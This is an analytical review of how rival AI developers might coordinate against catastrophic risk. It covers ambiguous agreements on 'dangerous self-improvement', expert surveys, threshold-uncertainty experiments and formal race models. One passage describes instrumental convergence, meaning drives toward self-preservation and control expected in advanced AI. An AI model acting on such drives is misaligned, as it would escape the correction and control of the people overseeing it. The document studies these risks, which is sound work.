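Halpern and Piermont write about buyers and sellers, and the following application to AI companies is not theirs. Two hypothetical firms fear recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. They publicly agree not to start any project that amounts to "dangerous self-improvement". Firm A takes the phrase to mean that AI systems do most of the research on their successors. Firm B takes it to mean that each new model takes less time to arrive than the last. Neither firm has thought of the other's definition.

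The table shows how the two definitions apply to four possible projects, along with two proxies that the firms might use instead. The proxies are limits on the computing power used in a training run and on a model's score in a test of research skill.

| Project | Banned by A's definition? | Banned by B's definition? | Banned by a computing limit? | Banned by a score limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
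| **Automated boom:** AI does most of the research, with huge training runs and ever faster releases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Quiet automation:** AI does most of the research, with small runs and releases at a steady pace | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Human sprint:** people do most of the research, with huge runs and ever faster releases | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Weather model:** people train one huge model to forecast the weather | No | No | Yes | No |

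The agreement works for the automated boom and the weather model. It fails when B starts a project of quiet automation, which B believes is allowed and A considers a clear breach. A human sprint by A would cause the same dispute with the roles reversed. As in the swap example, neither firm can propose a clause to prevent this, because the clause would have to mention both tests.

In Halpern and Piermont's logic, a concept has a definite meaning in each state, even if nobody knows it, and the buyer's contract takes effect according to that meaning. The firms are worse off in this respect because "dangerous self-improvement" may have no settled meaning, and they have no court that could decide on one.

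Suspicion about definitions can make a firm race even if it trusts its rival. Suppose A is 95 per cent sure that B will keep the promise as B understands it, but suspects that B understands it differently. A can't say how, but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B's next project is one that A would call dangerous and B would not. If these chances are independent, A's confidence that B will hold back, in the sense A cares about, is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76 per cent. In the two-firm game, that is enough for A to hold back if racing harms only the firm that races (a threshold of 50 per cent), but not if any racing harms both (about 86 per cent). If A had suspected nothing, its confidence would have stayed at 95 per cent and it would have held back in both versions. A vague agreement may therefore last as long as nobody looks at it closely, which could give both firms a reason not to ask what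 the other means.

A limit on computing power would remove much of this doubt, because both firms understand computing power and can measure it without learning each other's definition of danger. But the limit would ban the weather model, which nobody fears, and permit the quiet automation that A fears. It would also reward firms for making progress with smaller runs, so it could become a worse proxy for danger once they adopt it.

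A score limit covers quiet automation, since systems that can do most of the research should do well on the test, but it permits the human sprint. It is also easier to evade, because the developer chooses which version of a model to submit for testing and when. The score measures what a model can do, while A's definition concerns what the firm uses it for. Developers also dispute how to measure progress.

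The firms could combine the two proxies and stop if a project exceeds either limit. This would ban every project that either firm fears, but it would also ban the weather model. It resembles the buyer's contract, in which adding *P* corrected the mistake that the words "quantum computer" would have caused. But the buyer knew every way her proxy could go wrong, because the example has only three states. Developers don't have a complete list of dangerous projects to check a proxy against, and once they all accept one, they may not look for the dangerous projects it leaves out.

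### Telling each other what the danger is

The firms could instead compare definitions. *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) describes a public procedure for doing this. In its example, two contractors bid for a complex project. One has thought of cost items *a* and *b* and bids 64, while the other has thought of *b* and *c* and bids 67. The first bid is lower only because it leaves out *c*. A mediator collects both bids and announces the combined list of *a*, *b* and *c*. Each contractor must then submit a new bid that covers the whole list without changing the prices it already gave. The first contractor adds 16 for *c*, which brings its bid to 80. The rounds continue until nobody has anything to add.

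Pram and Schipper prove that, with the right payments, the contractors do best to reveal everything they are aware of, so the mediator doesn't need to know the full list in advance. The mediator can then choose the best overall outcome given what the contractors know between them. A safety institute could in principle collect definitions of dangerous self-improvement in the same way, and publish a list that includes both A's test and B's test.

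The proof assumes that the mediator can pay or charge the participants, and that each participant's payoff depends only on the outcome and its own circumstances. The second assumption fits a contractor's costs, but whether A should fear a project depends partly on what B has discovered about it. The first fails too, because no institute has the power to pay or charge frontier developers in this way. Without the payments, a firm may have good reason to keep its definition private, because a detailed account of what would make research dangerous could reveal to rivals which research works. Halpern and Piermont note a similar problem in ordinary contracts, where one party may leave out a clause to avoid alerting the other to an issue.

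Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, give another reason for silence. Suppose inspectors grade restaurants from A to F. If all customers know the scale, every restaurant except perhaps the worst will display its grade, since customers would assume a missing grade was bad. But a restaurant owner may hide a B if he thinks customers don't know the scale and will take it for a pass-or-fail mark. A developer that meets four of its own five safety criteria might keep quiet for the same reason, if it expects the public to treat anything short of five as failure.

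Halpern and Piermont mainly study how people's beliefs should change when they become aware of something new. A person who suspects she is missing something thinks in terms of placeholders, which they call shadow propositions. When she learns a new term, she works out which placeholder it might fit and revises her beliefs. This can also change her opinion of other people. Someone who thinks he understands a situation fully may conclude that a person acting strangely is irrational. If he then discovers a consideration he had missed, he should think it more likely that the person had a good reason.

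Comparing definitions could help even after an agreement has broken down. When A sees B automate its research, A will probably conclude that B lied. If A then learns that B had a different test in mind, an honest misunderstanding becomes more plausible, and A may be willing to try a better-written agreement.

### How evenly people in the industry understand the risks

Two studies give some idea of whether real developers differ in this way, though neither examined the leaders of frontier developers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, of whom about 66 per cent were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers. Of the 111, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only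 the term. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. It is one of the standard reasons for expecting advanced AI to be hard to control.

The 77 per cent figure also leaves out a good deal of disagreement. In the same survey, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent of them must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, but someone who holds both probably wants different precautions from someone who thinks the risks are understated.

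The figure of 63 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can have an idea without knowing its name. In the survey, 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so some of them must have been unfamiliar with the term for it. Experts were often unfamiliar with technical terms outside safety too, and about 41 per cent knew little or nothing of Markov random fields, a topic in university machine learning courses.

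Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. People may also read about the risks because they are already concerned. When Field had participants read short passages about AI, including arguments that it is dangerous, their opinions barely moved. About 10 per cent of the people Field emailed responded, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to, so the survey can't show how many experts lack these concepts. It does show that many endorse a general warning without knowing the specialist vocabulary behind it.

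For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who were building AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out tasks with some autonomy. The developers were alert to risks that could spoil their own products. Nineteen talked about inaccurate models, 16 about agents whose actions nobody could explain or trace, and eight about agents breaking the rules they had been given. The developers paid much less attention to wider harms such as job losses. Nine said the technology was too new for their organisation to have established guidance, so they relied on their own judgement.

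People also differed in how responsible they felt for risks. Fifteen described risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to be someone else's job, and one said that regulation was "not really my concern". A chief executive who publicly acknowledges a danger may therefore be speaking for teams that are thinking about different parts of it or not thinking about it at all.

IBM is not a frontier developer, and the interviews were more about product risks than catastrophes. All the participants had worked on reducing risks, so they were probably more aware of those risks than most of their colleagues. Lee and colleagues also caution that developers who didn't mention a harm may still have known about it. Still, the interviews suggest that people notice the risks their work gives them a reason to notice. If that is also true of frontier developers, companies with different products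 and research methods would tend to define the same danger differently.

### When both sides understand the danger

Halpern and Piermont's logic explains why two firms may be unable to write the agreement they want, but not whether they would keep it. The people in their examples care only about which object they get, and they can rely on someone to enforce the contract. The examples don't include a race, in which a firm gains by breaking a promise that its rival keeps.

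The logic also doesn't explain how rival companies in an industry might come to share a definition. Their later work doesn't fully explain this either, though it describes how one person's beliefs change after learning a new term and when another person would choose to reveal it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) leaves open whether it is better to raise awareness in public or in private. For AI developers, a public explanation has the advantage that each firm would know its rivals had heard it too.

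A shared definition would not be enough either, even if A and B adopted both tests, published them and understood them perfectly. In a prisoner's dilemma, a clear agreement would only make it easier to see who broke it. In an assurance game, each firm would still need enough confidence in the other. The firms could also agree on what to measure without knowing the highest safe level.

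## Threshold experiments: knowing the danger but not where it begins

Governments agree that enough global warming would be catastrophic, but scientists cannot say exactly how much. AI developers could face the same difficulty even if they agreed on how to measure danger. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem with a laboratory game.

### Ten players and 150 chips

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could give up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip given earned each player in the group 5 cents, but if the group gave fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. The students bought chips from an €11 fund and had another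 €20 that they couldn't spend, so that nobody could lose their own money.

Before giving anything, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount. Everyone saw these figures, which weren't binding. The students practised five times with changing partners and then played once for money. The instructions never mentioned the climate, and Barrett and Dannenberg think the results apply equally to other dangerous thresholds, such as the point where a fish stock collapses.

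Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15, and eight of them avoided the disaster. In each of the other two, a single player gave far less than promised. Ten more groups knew the threshold but not the exact loss, only that it would be between €10 and €20. All ten avoided the disaster.

The remaining 20 groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Half of them were also unsure about the size of the loss. A computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold after the groups had contributed. All 20 groups fell short of it. Sixteen gave so little that disaster was certain, and the other four had chances of between 7 and 20 per cent of avoiding it.

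Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested narrower ranges with 300 more students. The table combines the two experiments, with ten groups in each row. A pledge counts as kept if the player gave at least that amount.

| Threshold (chips) | Loss | Average pledge | Average contribution | Players who kept their pledge | Groups sure to escape |
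|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98% | 8 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 98% | 10 |
| 145–155 | €15 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 80% | 4 (the rest had a 30–80% chance) |
| 140–160 | €15 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 55% | 0 |
| 135–165 | €15 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 46% | 0 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18% | 0 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 15.5 | 8.0 | 25% | 0 |

Cooperation broke down somewhere between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, which is where the theory had put the break.

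### What one more chip is worth

Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and nine players give 135 between them. The tenth player's 15 chips then determine whether the group reaches it. Giving them costs the player €6, but returns 75 cents and prevents a loss of €15. If the others give nothing, the tenth player can't reach 150 alone and does best to give nothing too. This is an assurance game, in which each player does best to give if the others do. Barrett writes that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

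When the threshold could be anywhere in a range, a player can no longer be sure that any particular chip matters. If the range is *w* chips wide, one more chip inside it raises the group's chance of escape by 1/*w*. To the player who buys it, that is worth €15/*w*, plus the 5 cents that every chip earns. All ten players together have only 100 cheap chips, so getting into the range means buying some at €1. Buying one is worthwhile when

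15/*w* + 0.05 ≥ 1, that is, when *w* ≤ 15/0.95 ≈ 15.8

An expensive chip costs €1. It is worth €1.55 to its buyer when the range is 10 chips, 80 cents when it is 20, and only 20 cents when it is 100. At a range of 100, each of the other nine players also gains 20 cents, so the group gains €2 from each chip. All ten would be better off if everyone gave the full 20 chips, but each would do better still by holding back. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma again, even though nobody doubts the danger.

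Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect, because the average loss is still €15 and the calculation stays the same. That is encouraging for AI developers, whose leaders disagree about how bad a disaster would be and how likely it is. Mengesha (2026) applies the climate experiments to AI companies in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but writes that cooperation also collapses when the consequences of crossing the threshold are uncertain, which is the opposite of what Barrett and Dannenberg found.

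Mengesha also explains the collapse differently, attributing it to players' doubts about how the others will respond. If those doubts were the whole problem, developers could do much to solve it by publishing their plans, as Mengesha proposes. But in Barrett and Dannenberg's model, a player facing the 100–200 range should still buy only the ten cheap chips, even if certain that the other nine players would give 20 each.

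### Pledging more and giving less

The students all knew that missing the threshold meant disaster, and knew that the others had been given the same instructions and test questions. The average proposal rose from 152 chips when the threshold was known to 166 when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Groups facing that range pledged 158 chips on average, which made them look more cautious than groups with a known threshold, but they gave only 77.

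In a questionnaire afterwards, players who had faced a known threshold or the narrowest range mostly said they used their pledges to signal what they meant to give. Players in the wider ranges mostly said they had wanted to get others to give more. Some proposed less than 200 because they thought a lower target would be more believable. With a range of 135–165 or 100–200, players' pledges had almost no correlation with what they gave (−0.01 and 0.10).

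Players with a known threshold also gained from each other's generosity, so they had the motive to exaggerate that Aumann described, but nearly all of them kept their promises. For the wider ranges, selfish players were predicted to give nothing, but many students gave exactly their ten cheap chips. A developer might similarly adopt the cheap precautions and put off the expensive ones, while sincerely recommending both.

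### More rounds and a warning halfway

Companies make repeated choices, as did the 180 students in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014), who played ten rounds in groups of six. Each student started with €40, contributed nothing, €2 or €4 per round, and could see what the others gave. If a group's total contributions fell short of a threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. When the students knew that the threshold was €120, every group reached it. Other groups knew only that it was one of 13 equally likely values from zero to €240, and their contributions were more erratic.

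Other groups didn't even know the odds. A student in another room, who didn't know the task's purpose, decided how many of the 52 balls in a bag would carry each value. Uncertainty hurt groups most in this version, which is also the closest to AI developers' position, because there are no agreed odds for where AI becomes uncontrollable. Groups did better when members made early, credible commitments.

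In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) repeated the game with 240 people in Australia and added an unexpected warning before the sixth round. Ten groups learned that the threshold, which could have been anywhere from zero to $240, was between $84 and $156. Ten others learned it was between $108 and $132.

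The average chance of escape was 90 per cent with a known threshold, 42 per cent with no warning, 38 per cent after the vague warning and 61 per cent after the precise one. The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, and players who received it gave at least as much as they had pledged. But with so few groups, the rise from 42 to 61 per cent could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups reached the $132 that guaranteed safety, although this required just $22 from each player.

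The groups without a warning had only a 42 per cent chance of escape even though they cooperated almost fully. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a perfectly cooperative group without a warning should have given about $107, for a 44 per cent chance, and the real groups gave $101. Their odds were worse than even because complete safety would have cost all $240 they had. Developers who trusted each other completely might likewise decide together to accept a large risk if the only sure precaution were to give up the technology.

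These studies don't show how precise a warning about AI would have to be. A range of 10 per cent either side of the midpoint helped in Australia, but a narrower one, of about 7 per cent either side, failed in Magdeburg, where the payoffs were different. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that the best way to locate a threshold is to get closer to it, and by then it may be too late to stop.

### Paying to find out

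Developers can investigate where the danger begins, though that takes money and time. Stangenberg and Xu (2025), in *You Know, So I Know!*, had pairs of players contribute towards a shared bonus, with a threshold that was equally likely to be low or high. A single player could meet the low threshold, but the high one required everything both players had. Pairs succeeded 27 per cent of the time. When players could privately buy a hint that was right 90 per cent of the time, the success rate rose to 39 per cent. It rose to 50 per cent when each player could also see whether the other had bought a hint, but not the hint itself.

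Players gave more if their partner had bought a hint and less if their partner hadn't. A developer might therefore reassure rivals by letting them see that it is studying a danger, even if it keeps the findings secret. But these players were trying to earn a bonus rather than avoid a disaster. Stangenberg and Xu mention an experiment by Deb and colleagues in which unequal groups of four faced a loss, and the chance to buy information had negative effects.

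Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, name AI as one of the problems their mathematical model might describe. In the model, a group avoids the danger if enough members contribute. If contributing costs a tenth of a member's wealth and failure brings a 50 per cent chance of losing all of it, contributing is worthwhile only when the member has more than a 20 per cent chance of tipping the result. Knowing the threshold helps a member judge that chance. But this knowledge is never worth more than the cost of contributing, because a member could always contribute without it, and knowing the threshold would then save at most the cost of a useless contribution.

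Cheap information therefore made groups in the model more successful, and expensive information made them less successful. Groups did better when buyers shared what they learned, and worse when false information circulated, especially if it started with well-connected members. Frontier developers are well connected in this sense, because governments and the public get much of their information about the most capable models from them.

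### From poker chips to AI companies

The dividing line rises with the size of the loss, so coordination is possible under more uncertainty when the disaster is worse. If the students had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, even the 100–200 range would have been an assurance game. Extinction is a far greater loss. The experiments therefore show that uncertainty can prevent coordination when the loss people act on is modest compared with the cost of caution, but not that it must do so among AI developers.

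Doubt about whether there is any threshold has the opposite effect. A student who thought there was only a 50 per cent chance of one would count the €15 loss as €7.50. The widest tolerable range would then shrink from 15.8 chips to 7.9, so even 145–155 would be too wide. Even so, Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) found that players cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none, as Hurlstone and colleagues recount.

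Having few developers should make coordination somewhat easier. Barrett and Dannenberg expected it to be harder for groups of ten than for the smaller groups in earlier studies. Inequality between developers is more of a problem. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software forced rich players to give nothing and poor players to give the maximum for the first three rounds. Once players were free to choose, the groups kept to much the same pattern. Non-binding pledges made groups far more likely to avoid catastrophe, since the rich could promise to make up the difference and the poor were willing to believe them. But everyone knew the threshold, and could see after each round whether the rich were paying.

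Developers also don't know how much time they have left. *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020) compared groups that knew they had ten rounds with groups that didn't know exactly when the game would end. The uncertainty had mixed effects, encouraging both reciprocation and polarization, so not knowing how much time is left may do less harm than not knowing where the danger starts.

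A more serious difference is that chips are pooled, so a generous player can make up for a stingy one, whereas if one company trains a model past the danger point, its rivals' restraint doesn't undo that. However, companies can move the threshold as well as look for it. Suppose safety research lowered the range from 100–200 chips to 50–150. The range would be just as wide, and €1 chips would still not be worth their price. But a group that gave only its 100 cheap chips would now have a 50 per cent chance of escape instead of none, and each player would want to give them if the others did. Research that reduces the precautions needed could thus help even if nobody learns where the threshold is, provided that companies don't use the added safety margin to go faster.

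*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is framed more like the industry. Its 338 participants played in pairs, as companies developing a technology, for at least five rounds. Unsafe development paid more and moved a company forward 1.5 steps instead of one, but raised its own risk of losing everything if it won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often at 60 per cent as at 90. They were more likely to choose it when their opponent had just done so, and when they were behind rather than ahead. The experimenters found these patterns after their planned comparisons failed, and cannot be sure that one choice caused the next. The game also had no shared threshold, but a rival's last move predicted behaviour better than the size of the danger did.

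Because nobody can count on science to locate a climate threshold precisely, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the payoffs. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricts trade with countries that haven't joined. They did not test a sanction, but the size needed can be calculated from the payoffs in their game. In the 100–200 version, a fine of 80 cents for each chip a player withheld would restore the assurance game. With a fine above 95 cents, a player would do best to give all 20 chips even if nobody else gave any.

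## Models of firms racing under a shared risk of disaster

In the threshold experiments, everyone paid into the same pot and nobody won a prize for coming first. AI developers compete with each other, so a cautious one also falls behind. Economists and AI researchers have modelled such races mathematically. In the models below, every competitor knows from the start that the technology could bring disaster on them all, and knows that the others know it. The models therefore assume the shared knowledge that a completely successful public acknowledgement would create, and show when the race would continue anyway.

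### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, with all values between 0 and *µ* equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing, and when it is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

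If the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose it leads by 0.3 and chooses a safety level *s*. The runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety level to just below *s* − 0.3, which would also be its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. When *e* is 1, that payoff is zero, so the runner-up will overtake unless *s* is 0.3 or less. The leader therefore chooses 0.3 and wins with a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If the two teams are level, neither takes any precautions.

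The table uses the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues to compare three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Highest capability (*µ*) | Risk if they know nobody's | Risk if they know only their own | Risk if they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
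| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. For two bitter rivals, seeing each other's capabilities raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when teams care less about losing and capability matters less, as the last row shows.

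Their result also depends on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption in a similar model of two states. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × its lead)), where *m* is the race's "decisiveness", which Armstrong and colleagues had in effect made infinite. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 52 per cent when *m* is 1, 62 per cent when *m* is 5 and 99 per cent when *m* is 50.

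States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that rivals are safer knowing each other's capabilities than knowing only their own, unless decisiveness is high, in which case the danger from close races outweighs the benefit. They cite the Manhattan Project as a race in which ignorance was dangerous. The US government did not know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

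They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. On that reasoning, the danger Armstrong and colleagues described is more serious for AI if progress comes mainly from making existing kinds of model larger. A wide gap between rivals is not always safe, either. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raised the risk between bitter enemies. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a state that is behind waits to catch up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if it is not very capable.

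### A disaster that waiting cannot prevent

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared disaster may have no effect on a race at all. Two players, which Tan describes as states, must decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and gives the player that deployed it a prize of *V*. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that costs each player *D*. If the winner takes the whole prize, the players can expect:

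- Deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The expected harm, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Each player wants to deploy first whenever *πV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is. Suppose *π* is one half, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100. Each player then wants to be first if the prize, *V*, exceeds 20, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds 120. If *D* rises to 1,000, the first threshold stays at 20 and the second rises to 1,020. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect a loss.

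In Tan's model, the risk of disaster doesn't affect a player's choice between waiting and deploying, because Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys with the same chance of disaster. Abraham and colleagues found that a large enough danger makes mutual restraint possible, but their players choose before a race begins, while Tan's are already racing.

A small change to the model shows how much depends on this. Let *q* be the probability that the rival would wait too, in which case there is no disaster and both players get nothing. Deploying is then better only if

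*V* > [*I* + *q*(1 − *π*)*D*] / *π*

When *q* is zero, this is Tan's result. But if *q* is 10 per cent, the prize has to exceed 30 when *D* is 100, and 120 when *D* is 1,000. The size of the disaster matters again as soon as the players see any chance of mutual restraint. A public statement could therefore have a large effect on players who believed it and had previously been certain that their rivals would go ahead.

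Acknowledging a danger can also make a race worse, because a developer that believes the danger is enormous and trusts itself more than its rivals has a reason to speed up. Suppose a player thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has only 40 per cent. With *D* at 100, deploying first reduces the expected harm by 10, which is exactly what deployment costs, so the player would go first for any prize, however small. A larger *D* strengthens the incentive. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium" and cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who have justified racing in this way.

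Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they don't change the payoffs. The paper proposes either penalising a player that deploys unsafely or sharing the prize. The penalty would have to be 2*D* to make players as careful as their joint interest requires, and Tan concedes that nobody could afford that if *D* is a global catastrophe. In the example, with *D* at 100, guaranteeing the loser about 45 per cent of the prize would make players equally careful.

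### Two firms that can change speed

Tan's players make only one decision, but a company can slow down, watch its rivals and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model firms that can do this. They wrote the paper after Amodei called for slower development that September. They ask whether firms interested only in profit could slow down without government intervention.

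Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. The more capable firm determines how advanced the technology is. A safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate called the hazard. A hazard of 0.1 a year means about a 9.5 per cent chance of disaster over a year. The hazard may grow as the leading firm's capability gets further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

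A firm's profit grows by a proportion *α* for each unit of capability it adds and shrinks by a smaller proportion *β* for each unit its rival adds. Both firms therefore gain when they advance together. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits but does them no other harm. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two strategies. In the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader gives up its lead by waiting, perhaps after first racing further past the safety threshold. Once the firms are level at the safety threshold, both advance at speed *g* and so stay out of danger. A strategy counts as an equilibrium here only if neither firm could gain by deviating from it at any position the firms might reach.

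If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, it determines which strategies are equilibria:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), only racing is.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, only pacing is.

When the hazard rises with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with a constant "effective hazard". Racing from the threshold is worth the same under this constant rate as under the rising one.

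The lower cutoff is the profit growth that each firm sacrifices when both slow from full speed to *g*. If the hazard is below this cutoff, the added safety is not worth the lost growth. A firm can also secure at least the value of joint racing by racing alone, so no agreement to pace would hold. The upper cutoff is the profit growth that a firm sacrifices by slowing down alone. It is higher because the rival keeps advancing and reducing the firm's profits. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a firm that is ahead would rather slow down for a while than race, even if it expects its rival never to slow.

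Between the cutoffs, a firm benefits from slowing down only if its rival does too. This range is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other, and it widens as competition becomes more damaging. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down at the threshold until its rival catches up. If both then pace, the slowdown leads to permanent safety. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing immediately.

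### A worked example

Let *r* be 0.3 a year, *α* − *β* be 0.2 and *g* be 0.5, with a constant hazard *λ* above the threshold. These numbers are invented, like the payoffs in the earlier one-shot example. The firms start tied at the threshold, and their payoffs are in multiples of their initial annual profit.

If both firms pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1 a year, so pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 to each firm. If both race, profits grow at 0.2 a year but may end at any time, so racing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + *λ*), or 1/(0.1 + *λ*). Pacing is worth more than racing when the hazard *λ* exceeds 0.1.

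This only compares what the firms get if they act together, and doesn't show what each would choose. The equilibrium cutoffs depend on *α* and *β* separately. If *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.1, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.15.

| Hazard (*λ*) | Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
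| 0.05 | 5% | 5 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 0.12 | 11% | 5 | 4.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 18% | 5 | 3.3 | Pacing |

In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing, but two firms that expect each other to race will race.

A call to slow down could also come too late to work, even though every firm would have agreed to it earlier. If the firms are level but already above the threshold, they lose growth by pausing until safety catches up, and the danger continues while they wait. With a hazard of 0.12, they would pause only if the wait were shorter than about five months, and with a hazard of 0.20, only if it were shorter than about 19 months. Otherwise, they would race permanently, even under the pacing strategy.

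Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.05 and 0.075. A hazard of 0.08, which allowed only racing before, would then allow only pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms can each make pacing easier and never make it harder.

### What a public statement could change

Fudenberg and Koh's three ranges suggest when a public statement could matter, though their model doesn't include such statements. Below the lower cutoff, a firm does better by racing no matter what its rival intends, so reassurance about the rival makes no difference. Above the upper cutoff, the racing strategy breaks down even without a statement. A statement could decide the outcome only between the two cutoffs, by leading each firm to expect that the other will pace.

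Firms in that middle range could also make their restraint conditional. Fudenberg and Koh show that both firms can keep pacing permanently if each would respond to any break in the pacing by racing forever. Such restraint would be a coordinated precaution. But the threat of permanent racing cannot sustain permanent pacing below the lower cutoff, because racing forever is not a punishment there.

Aumann's objection to cheap talk applies even in the middle range, because a firm that intends to race also gains if its rival slows down.

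A statement could also move firms from one range to another by changing what they believe about the hazard. In the example, pacing would become possible if a developer convinced its rival that the hazard was 0.12 instead of 0.05. That is a large change, however. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, spread evenly over ten years of racing, implies a hazard of only about 0.01 a year, a tenth of the lower cutoff.

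The cutoff is so high partly because the firms in the model care only about their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. In the example, with a hazard of 0.01, joint pacing becomes worth more than joint racing once a firm counts the disaster as an additional loss of about 127 times its initial annual profit. Leaders who are seriously worried about extinction might put the loss much higher. A public statement could then matter because it shows rivals what a company's leaders value, as well as how likely they think disaster is.

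Convincing firms that the danger is greater doesn't always slow them down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper from July, consider what happens if the danger persists after development stops. A firm then continues until the proportional gain in profit from a little more capability falls to

*λ*′ / (*r* + *λ*)

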